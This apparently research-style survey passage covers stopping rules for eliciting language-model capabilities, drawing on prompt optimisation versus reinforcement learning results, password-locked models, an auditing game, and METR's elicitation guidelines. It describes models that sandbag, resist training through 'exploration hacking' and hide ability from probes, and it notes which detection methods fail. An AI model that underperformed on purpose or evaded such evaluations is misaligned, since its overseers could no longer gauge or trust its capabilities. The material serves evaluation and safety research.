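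When the agent can retry, dropping them would have been right, because prompt refinement scored highest at eight hours. If it has only one attempt, two of the three leading routes are unavailable. Longer runs would lead early and level off after 2.5 hours, leaving 5.5 hours, which is just enough for two new workflows and a final test but too little for self-training. A rule that started with the quickest route would therefore have left too little time for fine-tuning before gathering any evidence about it. The published results don't settle whether that would have been a mistake, because replaying the rule would require the plotted scores.

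Repeated sampling is the one route certain to have diminishing returns. If the agent solves exercise $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the expected share of $M$ exercises that it solves within $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

After $k$ attempts, one more raises the expected share of tasks solved by the average of $p_i(1-p_i)^k$, where $p_i$ is the chance of solving task $i$ in a single attempt. This gain never increases as $k$ grows, so the elimination test for rising curves applies to repeated sampling, apart from noise in the scores. This argument doesn't justify using the test for self-training, which produces nothing for six hours and then a finished model.

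The routes also affect one another. Training for five passes over the 33 successful attempts improved the test score regardless of how many attempts the agent had. Training for ten passes raised the single-attempt score on the development exercises but made the model's attempts more alike, which lowered its score when it had many attempts.

Suppose one model solves every exercise 60% of the time, while another always solves the same 70% of the exercises and never solves the rest. With one attempt per exercise, the second model scores higher, 70% to 60%. With two attempts, the first model reaches 84% and the second stays at 70%. An evaluator who picks a fine-tuned model by its single-attempt score may therefore pick the wrong one for a test that allows ten attempts.

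### Prompt optimisation against reinforcement learning

A second set of experiments measures effort by the number of attempts at a task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning (RL), which changes a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. In the RL method used, GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem.

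GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and improves it in a loop:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training tasks.
2. Give a language model the transcripts, scores and any error messages, and have it rewrite the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, test it on a validation set and add it to the pool.
4. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average validation score.

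The table shows test scores for the model Qwen3-8B in the current version of the paper. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every task.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (question answering) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (fact-checking) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
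| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score within 243 to 1,179 attempts, depending on the task. Comparing validation scores after 1,200 attempts each would therefore have shown prompting level or ahead on all six tasks. Dropping GRPO at that point would have saved nearly 23,000 attempts per task and been the right choice on five of the six. On AIME-2025, it would have lowered the test score by six points, or about two of the test's 30 problems.

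GEPA also shows the drawback of pursuing only the current leader. It records which prompts score highest on each validation task and chooses the next one to improve from among them, favouring those that lead on many tasks. On four of the tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompt. Always improving the prompt with the best average raised it by only 6.1 points, because the search soon got stuck on one prompt it could not improve.

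Prompts can also be reused across models. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini directly. A team that tests a new model every few months may therefore get most of the gain from prompting by reusing its old prompts, whereas weights trained for one model generally cannot be reused in another.

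How much prompting adds depends heavily on the starting point. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, ran GEPA on the same model and benchmark, but the score started at 63.0 and rose only to 65.8. The final scores are close, although one gain is eleven times the other. An evaluator who expected a 31-point gain based on the first result would badly overestimate how much prompting adds to an agent that already has a good prompt.

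### When longer training overtakes prompting

GRPO's 24,000 attempts are few for RL, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work typically uses up to hundreds of thousands. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for much longer. Agrawal is also one of that paper's lead authors. The table gives percent accuracy on CodeIO, where the model predicts code's output, and on a hard version of HoVer.

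| | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA prompt, no training | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| RL alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then RL | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| GEPA and RL in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

RL finished about 10 points ahead of prompting on both tasks. On CodeIO, it had trained for 1,100 steps of 256 attempts each, or about 280,000 attempts, nearly 12 times the budget in the GEPA paper. Together, the two papers suggest that prompting leads at small budgets and RL at large ones, as in the running example. But they used different tasks and RL methods, so the budget may not be the only reason for the reversal. A rule that dropped RL once prompting was ahead would have lost 11 points on CodeIO.

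The GEPA prompt raised the score by more than seven points before training but made almost no difference after it. Tiwari and colleagues also gave the first stage a much larger prompting budget on HoVer-hard, but the score after training stayed about the same, at 18.5 compared with 18.7. An evaluator who already plans a long training run may therefore gain little from optimizing the prompt first. Alternating between prompt optimization and training did help, because each new prompt was fitted to the model as it was at that point in training.

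Counting training steps alone would exaggerate this advantage. On CodeIO, the alternating method matched RL's best score in a third as many steps. It needed about half as many attempts in total, including those GEPA used to test prompts. Each step also took twice as long, so the method took about a third less time overall.

### How a prompt can start a stalled training run

Tiwari and colleagues found that RL alone started slowly on the artificial task of finding a path between two points in a network. It scored close to zero for about 250 steps before improving. When they alternated RL with GEPA, the score began to rise at around step 50.

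The delay follows from how GRPO and similar methods learn. If a group of attempts at one problem earns rewards with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, attempt $i$ receives the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

in the next update, with a small constant added to $\sigma$ in practice to avoid dividing by zero. When every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the mean, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the chance of success is 0.1% per attempt, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success. If a better prompt raises the chance to 5%, 34% of them do. The prompt might look like a small success on its own, but it would give training over 40 times as many useful groups.

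Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P^2O*, tested whether attempts are better spent on evolving prompts than on more training. They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 hard mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. GRPO scored 54.8, 54.9 and 54.7 with 6, 8 and 12 attempts per problem in each pass over the data. P^2O used six attempts per problem for training and the equivalent of two more to evolve prompts for problems that the model had solved at most once in six tries. It then trained the model to produce the resulting solutions without the prompts. It scored 63.0, about eight points above GRPO with eight attempts.

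Someone who watched only GRPO would have seen a flat curve and concluded that fine-tuning could bring no further gains. The gain also depended on careful prompt optimisation. When Lu and colleagues replaced GEPA with one round of reflection on each hard problem, the average fell to 50.4, below the average for plain GRPO.

### What a second family adds

The bandit model assumes that each arm's results are independent of work on the others. *Beyond Weight Updates* (Chen, 2026) gives a simple test of this assumption for scaffolding and fine-tuning, with success rates in percent.

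| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | New scaffold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 31 | 52 | 48 | 61 |
| OfficeBench (office work) | 28 | 49 | 51 | 63 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 35 | 55 | 46 | 64 |

On the software benchmark, the new scaffold added 17 points to the original model but only 9 to the fine-tuned one. On the other two benchmarks, its gain fell from 23 to 14 and from 11 to 9. Scaffolding and fine-tuning fixed some of the same failures, but using only the best single family would have scored 9 to 12 points below the combination.

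These figures come from a preprint by one independent researcher, and the budgets were far from equal. Fine-tuning took about 800 H100-hours. Chen counts no GPU time for the scaffold search, but this omits the compute needed to run the agent when testing each candidate. The paper gives only final scores, not the intermediate scores a bandit rule would have used.

The option of combining methods also affects whether to drop arms early. In the running example, an equal split leaves the evaluator with a finished prompt, scaffold and fine-tuned model, and testing them together would take little extra work. Successive halving drops fine-tuning at 30 points, so there is no good fine-tuned model to put in the scaffold. However, parts that a team develops separately may work less well together. On HoVer-hard, Tiwari and colleagues' alternately trained model scored 21.2% with the prompt that had evolved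 alongside it and 17.9% with one optimised for the original model.

### Why the order matters

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, made an early attempt to find the best order for prompt optimization and fine-tuning. Their method, BetterTogether, alternates prompt steps (P), which select worked examples from the model's own correct answers, with weight steps (W), which fine-tune the model on its own correct answers. They tested seven sequences of up to three steps, using three small models on HotPotQA, school mathematics (GSM8K) and classifying iris flowers from measurements.

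A greedy rule applied to these results would start with whichever single step scores higher, repeatedly add the published next step that raises the score most, and stop when none raises it.

| Model and task | P alone | W alone | Greedy rule | Best sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotPotQA | 33.8 | 22.9 | 37.6 | 37.6 (P, W, P) |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 46.4 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 48.3 (W, P) |
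| Mistral 7B, Iris | 57.3 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 66.7 (W, P) |
| Llama 2 7B, HotPotQA | 33.3 | 12.2 | 33.3 | 34.8 (P, W, P) |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 26.0 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 27.3 (P, W) |
| Llama 2 7B, Iris | 56.7 | none | 64.0 | 65.3 (P, W, P) |
| Llama 3 8B, HotPotQA | 46.9 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 46.9 (P) |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 78.9 (W, P) |
| Llama 3 8B, Iris | 79.3 | 37.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 (P, P) |

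The prompt step scored higher than the fine-tuning step in every first comparison, so a rule that eliminates the weaker arm would have dropped fine-tuning each time. Yet seven of the nine best sequences include a fine-tuning step, and three begin with one. The greedy rule finds the best sequence in four cases and comes within 1.5 points of it in four more. In the remaining case, Mistral on the Iris task, it falls 7.4 points short. The best sequence there starts with the step that initially scored much worse.

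On Iris, Llama 2 scored 56.7 after a prompt step, fell to 26.7 after fine-tuning and rose to 65.3 after another prompt step. A team that stopped when fine-tuning halved the score would have missed the later gain. Fine-tuning could not have come first, because the model got every answer wrong before any prompt work and so had produced no correct answers to train on.

Most of these losses are small. An evaluator who permanently dropped fine-tuning after the first comparison would have finished an average of 1.9 points below the best sequence. Some of that gap is luck, because the highest of seven noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate, and the Iris test has only 50 flowers.

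A later test found even less benefit from fine-tuning before the prompt step. *ClusterFewshot* (2026), which presents a newer way of choosing worked examples, reports results for BetterTogether sequences on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With Soylu and colleagues' original prompt optimiser, fine-tuning first raised the average from 85.6 to 87.2, but the three runs varied by about as much. With the new optimiser, the average rose only from 87.8 to 87.9, and with a third it fell from 84.8 to 83.1. A better prompt optimiser can evidently make the extra fine-tuning step pointless on a task the model already does well.

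### Treating combinations as arms

One remedy is to make every sequence of steps a separate arm. If each step goes to one of $K$ families, the number of sequences with at most $m$ steps is

$$K+K^2+\dots+K^m=\frac{K^{m+1}-K}{K-1}$$

For three families, that gives the following numbers.

| Most steps allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 3 | 12 | 39 | 363 | 88,572 |

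In the running example, there are about 300 trillion possible sequences of up to 30 one-unit steps across the three families. If only the amount of work on each family mattered and not its order, there would be just 5,456 possibilities, which is the number of ways to divide up to 30 units among three families. But Soylu and colleagues' results suggest that the order can matter.

Sequences that begin with the same steps can share work. Trying all 39 sequences of up to three steps takes 102 steps if the team starts each from scratch, but only 39 if it saves every intermediate version and continues from there. Even 39 steps would exceed a budget of 30. The team would also have to adapt the bandit method to account for the overlap between these arms, since the standard methods would treat progress on one as irrelevant to the rest.

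Bandit methods work better once the prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuned models have been built. Ten of each can be combined in 1,000 ways, and each combination is a fixed arm that the evaluator can test one task at a time. Methods such as UCB-E with matrix completion suit this problem because results for one combination help predict results for others that share a part.

### Choosing the next step from the current state

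The other remedy is to ask which step would help most now. Let $s$ describe the current prompt, scaffold and weights together with the best score so far, $m(s)$, and let $b$ be the remaining budget. The best achievable expected score is

$$V(s,b)=\max\Big\{m(s),\;\max_{a:\,c_a\le b}\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_a,\,b-c_a)\big]\Big\}$$

where $c_a$ is the cost of step $a$ and $s_a$ is the uncertain state after it. The formula allows a step that lowers the score now if it makes a later step worth more, as fine-tuning did for Llama 2 on Iris. To use it, the evaluator would need a prediction for every step from every state, which the published experiments are far too few to supply.

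Looking only one step ahead is much easier. With three families, the team tries one step of each, keeps the best result and repeats, so three rounds take nine steps instead of 39. The greedy replay suggests that this usually comes close to the full search, but the team will drop any family whose first step lowers the score or changes nothing. Fine-tuning therefore needs the same protection as in the earlier methods, such as finishing the pipeline's set-up before the comparison starts.

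Tiwari and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind on HoVer-hard. They trained the model with RL and switched to prompt optimisation only when the average training reward stopped improving. The rule reached 20.6%, compared with 22.9% when they optimised the prompt every 6 steps and 20.4% when they did so every 48. It used only a fraction of the prompting effort of the 48-step schedule, but scored about two points below the 6-step schedule, probably because the prompt had stopped suiting the model long before the reward stopped improving.

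A language model could also choose the next step. In the experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues, an agent decided which prompts to test, on which tasks, and when to return to an earlier version. Using the same number of calls to the tested model, it scored 53.3% on Terminal-Bench to GEPA's 42.2%, and beat GEPA by one to two points on three other benchmarks. By contrast, Ashizawa and colleagues found that a model chose prompting strategies worse than chance. The newer agent could run code to analyse its past results, which may explain the difference. But it optimised only prompts in these runs, and nobody has shown that such an agent can judge when to switch from prompting to fine-tuning.

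Because the families interact, it is also harder to declare any one of them finished. On HoVer-hard, Tiwari and colleagues first trained a model with RL alone. Optimising its prompt with GEPA afterwards raised its score from 16.4% to 19.3%. A prompt finished before training may not suit the trained model. A team that has stopped working on prompts should therefore spend at least one more unit on them after it changes the weights or the scaffold, and should consider prompting exhausted only for the version of the system it last tested.

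## Testing stopping rules on models with known hidden abilities

A score can level off below the model's full ability, so researchers can test a stopping rule properly only on models whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a model to answer well when a password appears in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the elicitation team tries to get as close as possible to that score without the password.

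Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure success by a recovery rate. For a password-locked model it is

$$R=\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{locked score}}{\text{score with the password}-\text{locked score}}$$

A rate of 0 means the technique changed nothing, and a rate of 1 means it closed the whole gap. These locks imitate "sandbagging", the researchers' term for deliberately underperforming on a test.

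### What a few demonstrations recover

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to hide their ability on several tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them on correct answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it took a few hundred demonstrations to recover most of the hidden performance. They suggest that a full written answer carries more information and is harder to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits. An evaluator who stopped after four demonstrations would therefore have recovered most of the hidden performance on code but not on multiple choice.

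The quality of the demonstrations also limited how much ability training recovered. Locked models trained on demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B outperformed it but often stayed far below their password scores, however many demonstrations they received. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, training on reference explanations also left a large gap, while training on the strong-model answers that the lock had hidden nearly closed it. In both cases, a rule that stops when the curve goes flat would have stopped below the known ability, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped.

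Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL, which needs only a way to mark answers right or wrong. In one version, the model produced 640 answers per round for 50 rounds and trained on the best tenth each time. RL recovered most of the hidden performance on code but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

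### Locks that are harder to open

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), tested a stronger lock on the hidden ability. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), the lock used circuit breaking, a retraining method that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values. Fine-tuning still brought out the hidden ability, but steering, which adjusts the model's internal state while it runs, did not.

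Tan and colleagues found a similar split. They installed locks by prompting, fine-tuning and RL, and then edited the model's internal state at one layer. The edit recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed at every layer on circuit-broken models. The edit copies values from runs where the model answers honestly, and an evaluator facing an unknown lock may have no such runs.

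How well adding random noise to a model's weights reveals hidden abilities also depends on the type of lock. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports higher scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark where the prompt had told the model to underperform. Two noisy versions of Mistral Large, prompted to underperform, scored 100% on 30 mathematics problems, up from 66.6% without noise. Taylor and colleagues found much smaller gains on their own locked models. The best noise level multiplied the score by 1.09 on average on tasks where the models held back, and by 1.04 on tasks where they did not. Picking the best of several noise levels can produce a small gain by luck alone.

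Internal edits and noise belong to none of the three technique families, so an evaluator could fully explore prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning without trying them. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They switched off small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words, in four models told to underperform on MMLU. Choosing the heads with the most changed connections recovered more ability than choosing heads at random, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

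### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested elicitation under realistic time limits. A red team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked. A blue team had to work out which models were holding back and on which tasks. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes of the models' internal states, and classified one model correctly. It was then given 80 more hours and allowed to train the models as well, and finished with two correct.

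One locked model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and its weak response to prompting gave almost no indication of how it would respond to fine-tuning. Prompting helped Cedar less than it helped two models with no lock, but fine-tuning it on a single correct transcript from a task always raised its score on that task above the password score.

The second locked model, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises called Intercode CTF. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on these exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not raise its score on them. Using results on one task to predict results on another saves many runs when choosing prompts, but it could lead an evaluator to miss a narrow lock like Oak's.

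### Grading the rules on Oak

Taylor and colleagues did not apply a bandit stopping rule, so the following calculation is original to this report. The table lists the techniques used on Oak and their gains on the hacking exercises, in a plausible order from least to most effort. The blue team ran out of time before it could train on tool-using tasks, which suggests that the last technique takes the most preparation.

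| Technique | Gain in points | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 8 | 62% |
| Training against refusals | none | 0% |
| Training on a solved example from another task | none | 0% |
| Training on one solved hacking exercise | 35 | 269% |
| Password, for comparison | 13 | 100% |

We treat prompting and fine-tuning as two families, and assume that each training technique or round of new prompts takes one unit. We also assume that prompting gains its 8 points in the first unit and nothing afterwards, and that the team tries the training techniques in the order shown.

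The elimination test drops a family once its projected best score is no higher than another family's current score. After two units of fine-tuning with no gain, it would project no future gain and drop fine-tuning. Successive halving with a total of four units also spends two on each family, and it keeps prompting. With six units, it reaches the third training technique and keeps fine-tuning instead.

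| Rule | Best gain found | Compared with the password | Compared with the best technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination test on two families | 8 | 5 below | 27 below |
| Successive halving on two families, 4 units | 8 | 5 below | 27 below |
| Successive halving on two families, 6 units | 35 | 22 above | equal |
| Successive halving on four separate techniques, 8 units | 35 | 22 above | equal |
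| Stop after two techniques in a row without a new best | 8 | 5 below | 27 below |

During the game, the blue team's best gain on this task was also 8 points. Under the two rules that fail, the evaluator judges all of fine-tuning by two techniques that did not use the locked task. Making every technique a separate arm avoids this, because successive halving must then try each one at least once. The evaluator could also begin fine-tuning with an example from the locked task, which would prevent both rules from failing.

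The 35-point gain is probably somewhat too high because of selection bias. Taylor and colleagues scored Oak on the same exercises at several stages of training and kept the best result. But the failing rules missed 27 points, or about 21 of the 78 exercises, which is probably too many for luck to explain.

### When the known score is not the ceiling

On Oak, a rule could reach the full password score and still miss 22 points. The training example may have taught the model something new, or the password may have left part of its ability hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that password-locked models test only for abilities that a prompt could bring out, and that fine-tuning and tools can add others.

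The password score can also be lower than the model's score before it was locked. Taylor and colleagues ran a practice game with a locked model called Beren, made from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives its scores in percent.

| Task | Locked | With the password | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 29 | 46 | 56 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 20 | 32 | 41 |
| School science (ARC Challenge) | 62 | 75 | 92 |
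| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58 | 62 | 82 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81 | 86 | 98 |

On MMLU, a technique that raised Beren's score to 62 would have a recovery rate of 100%, even though the original model scored 20 points higher. Installing the lock may have destroyed some of the ability, or the password may not fully remove the lock, and the scores don't show which. A fairer test would compare the score reached under the stopping rule with the highest score obtained from the locked model by any method, and report the original model's score alongside them.

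### How deliberate underperformance corrupts the reward

Bandit methods can cope with noisy scores because random errors average out. Deliberate underperformance does not average out. Let $\mu_i$ be the success rate that technique $i$ would reach if the model did its best, and let $b_i$ be the amount it holds back under that technique. As the number of runs grows, the average score $\hat\mu_i$ settles at the wrong value:

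$$\hat\mu_i \to \mu_i-b_i$$

Suppose a model could solve 60% of tasks but solves only 30% under every prompt the evaluator tries. After 10,000 independent runs, a 95% confidence interval for one prompt's success rate would be about 29% to 31%, roughly 30 points below what the model could achieve.

Fine-tuning on the task may reduce $b_i$ to zero and raise the score by 30 points at once. The prompting scores would not predict this jump, because every prompt left $b_i$ unchanged. The exploration bonus in a method such as MaxUCB gives neglected arms another chance, but the bonus depends on how often the method has pulled an arm, not on whether the scores reflect the model's true ability. The evaluator therefore has to reserve effort for on-task fine-tuning in advance.

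A large jump after training does not prove that the model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues' unlocked models sometimes improved as well, and one gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond from a single demonstration. Unlike the blue team, an evaluator looking for the highest score does not need to know why the score rose. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluated task to remove possible sandbagging, since detecting it is less reliable.

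### When elicitation gives an upper bound

An observed score normally gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when a developer could use elicitation results as an upper bound on a model's performance in a particular deployment. The conditions depend on whether the danger comes from the model's users or from the model itself.

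A red team stands in for users who might misuse the model. If the team has more labour and skill than those users, its results plausibly bound what they could elicit. A hundred full-time contractors could probably outdo a lone attacker, but not the whole open-source community, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation as public methods improve. A team could use this comparison to set its minimum effort, regardless of the shape of its own score curve.

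The model itself may hold back in the evaluation and perform better in use. If a developer relies on fine-tuning to prevent this, the argument for an upper bound needs three claims:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

Each of the three claims has failed in experiments on locked models. Oak underperformed on hacking exercises but not on the other tasks used to train it, so the first claim was false. This can happen even when tasks are split randomly between training and testing. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, and a model that holds back only on the one about collusion. That task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set, in which case the model would never be trained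 on it.

The second claim fails when a demonstration is worse than the model's own best answer, because training then teaches the model to imitate the worse answer. Llama 7B's demonstrations had this effect. Redwood Research expects the same problem where a model can outperform human demonstrators or works best with methods that people would not use. Human graders may also fail to recognise the model's best work, which would undermine RL.

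The third claim fails when RL never samples a good answer to reinforce, as in the mathematics experiment. A model could cause this on purpose by avoiding its best strategies during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes 14-billion-parameter models that researchers trained to resist RL this way, though making them do so reliably took a lot of design work.

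Redwood Research also considers prompting a version of the model trained to help even with dangerous requests. This training should remove a general reluctance to help, but perhaps not underperformance aimed at a few important tasks. The developer would then need separate evidence that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely. Oak illustrates the difficulty, since training it against refusals did not raise its score on the hacking exercises.

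An evaluator could spend 300 units on prompts, watch the score level off, and still have none of this evidence about whether the three claims hold.

### Whether artificial locks resemble natural hidden ability

A real model's hidden ability may not depend on a simple trigger such as a password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model can learn one fixed rule about a password, whereas natural causes of hidden ability could depend on context in more complicated ways. Their locked models also attempted the tasks, which gave RL something to improve, and the answers those models hid came from a model already trained to do the tasks well. A model with naturally hidden ability may lack both advantages. Taylor and colleagues similarly think that abilities may be easier to elicit from their locked models than from a model that sandbags because of its own goals.

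Redwood Research argues that holding back is a simple behavior, so a few training examples may remove it whatever its cause. To test whether a lock's origin matters, Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models that were locked from the start with models locked by later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning unlocked both, but the models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations. Fine-tuning also worked on the circuit-broken models, where steering and single-layer edits failed. The evidence therefore supports fine-tuning on the task more strongly than it supports any ranking of the other techniques.

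Locked models can also exaggerate the value of fine-tuning, because they are built so that a small change in the weights can release a large hidden ability. On ordinary models, prompt optimisation often outperformed RL at small budgets. A team that chose its stopping rule using only locked models might spend too much on fine-tuning models with little to unlock. The team should also test the rule on ordinary models and record how much effort it wastes there.

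A failure on a locked model is more informative than a success. The elimination test missed Oak's ability because it used the results of off-task training to assess on-task training, and the same mistake could happen on a model with no password. Taylor and colleagues' two games included four locked models, and a rule that found the hidden ability in all four could still have a true failure rate as high as 53% on similar models, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row on independently built models. Tan and colleagues built 48, but from only three base models and four types of lock, so a rule that worked on one would probably work on many of the others for the same reason.

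## How evaluators decide today that they have tried enough

Evaluators today mostly use their own judgement to decide when to stop, and several organisations have written guidance to make that judgement more consistent. METR published the most complete early version of this guidance in March 2024, as part of an example protocol for testing whether a model could act dangerously on its own. METR (2024) wanted a small team to be able to complete the protocol for a few million dollars, so its elicitation guidelines require a moderate amount of work but do not require evaluators to find the most the model can do.

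### METR's three kinds of failure

The guidelines tell the evaluator to read the transcripts of failed attempts and sort the failures by how hard they would be to fix.

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, a bug cuts off the task instructions, or the agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left.
- A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
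- A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand that may cause problems on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

METR then sets out a procedure with a stopping rule.

1. Give the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best available scaffold.
2. Run it on the development set and find the most important causes of failure.
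3. Fix the spurious failures and make a genuine attempt at the others.
4. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and one of two further conditions holds. Either the evaluator has addressed every major type of failure, or has addressed the top five and found that new types keep appearing.
5. Run the test set. If a spurious failure turns up there, fix it and rerun the task, or simply count the run as a success. Leave the real failures as they are.

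METR counts some failed runs as successes because it wants to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without making the evaluator do all of that work. A failure that anyone could fix in an afternoon is weak evidence about the model's abilities.

When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these three kinds or respond to elicitation as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only."

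### Failure types as arms

In bandit terms, METR's arms are types of failure, and a pull is an attempt to fix one of them. This gives the evaluator information that scores alone do not. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate does not show whether more engineering would help the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would add.

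Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 development tasks, and the evaluator finds from the transcripts that cut-off instructions caused 18 of the failures and misread web pages caused 3. If the evaluator is right about the causes and a fix does not affect other tasks, fixing the first problem can add at most 18 points and fixing the second at most 3. The evaluator knows this before working on either. An evaluator following a bandit rule would have to work on both to learn which mattered more.

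The actual gain may be much smaller than the limit. After the fix, the agent might pass only 7 of the 18 tasks and fail the other 11 for reasons the bug had hidden. METR's second stopping condition covers this situation, where each round of fixes uncovers new types of failure.

Reading transcripts can also keep an evaluator from dropping a method that is slow to show gains. In the running example, the elimination test dropped fine-tuning after two units because its score stayed at 10. If the transcripts had shown the trained model producing malformed commands, the evaluator could not have stopped there under METR's procedure, because that is a spurious failure.

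The procedure does not specify which technique family to use to fix a problem. METR suggests either fine-tuning the agent that submits unchecked answers or giving it a scaffold that reports the remaining token budget and reminds it to check. A team could use transcripts to choose which problem to fix and a bandit rule to choose between the two remedies.

The limit of five types is also arbitrary. If 60 failures have 20 equally common causes, the top five account for only 15 of them. If the failures are concentrated in a few causes, the top five might account for 50. The evaluator could stop in either case, as long as new types kept appearing, so a report should state what share of the failures the team addressed.

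A model that underperforms on purpose could make the sorting useless, because a deliberate mistake in reasoning looks like a real failure. METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock changes the final score, but does not firmly require this.

### Review, declaration and safety margin

METR's guidelines let an outsider check whether the evaluator followed the procedure. A reviewer reads the transcripts of failed test runs and confirms that each has a summary and an acceptable reason for remaining a failure, such as a problem the team tried and failed to fix on the development set. Removing or rerunning faulty attempts should not lower the overall score, so the reviewer can treat a significant drop as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

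At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR acknowledges that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week, but the evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably do so.

When evaluators declare that they have tried enough, their claim also covers techniques they did not try. No bandit guarantee does this, but the evaluators' claim has no error rate. METR proposes testing the claim afterwards by asking a second team to improve the score and by comparing the model's later performance with the evaluators' projections.

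The protocol also adds a safety margin to the measured capability, to allow for improvements by the developer before the next evaluation and by outsiders if they steal the model. An evaluator who uses a margin can stop before finding the best technique, as long as the margin covers the capability they failed to elicit.

### Whether a bandit rule would have stopped at METR's result

In a GPT-4 experiment published alongside the guidelines, METR tried to estimate how large the margin should be. The 195 tasks came from 12 groups, and in groups with fewer than ten tasks, METR ran each task three times. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had levelled off.

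OpenAI's fine-tuning had raised the score from 5% to 30%, and METR's changes then raised it to 38%. The margin of error was 2 points for the first score and 6 for the other two. METR compares OpenAI's 26-point gain (before rounding) to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR made its changes in three rounds, starting with a new message format with built-in tool calls.

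If the margins of error are independent, METR's statistically insignificant gain could be anywhere from just below zero to about 16 percentage points. An evaluator would need about 550 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 38% at the usual 5% significance level. That figure assumes the agents face separate tasks, and it would probably be lower if they shared them.

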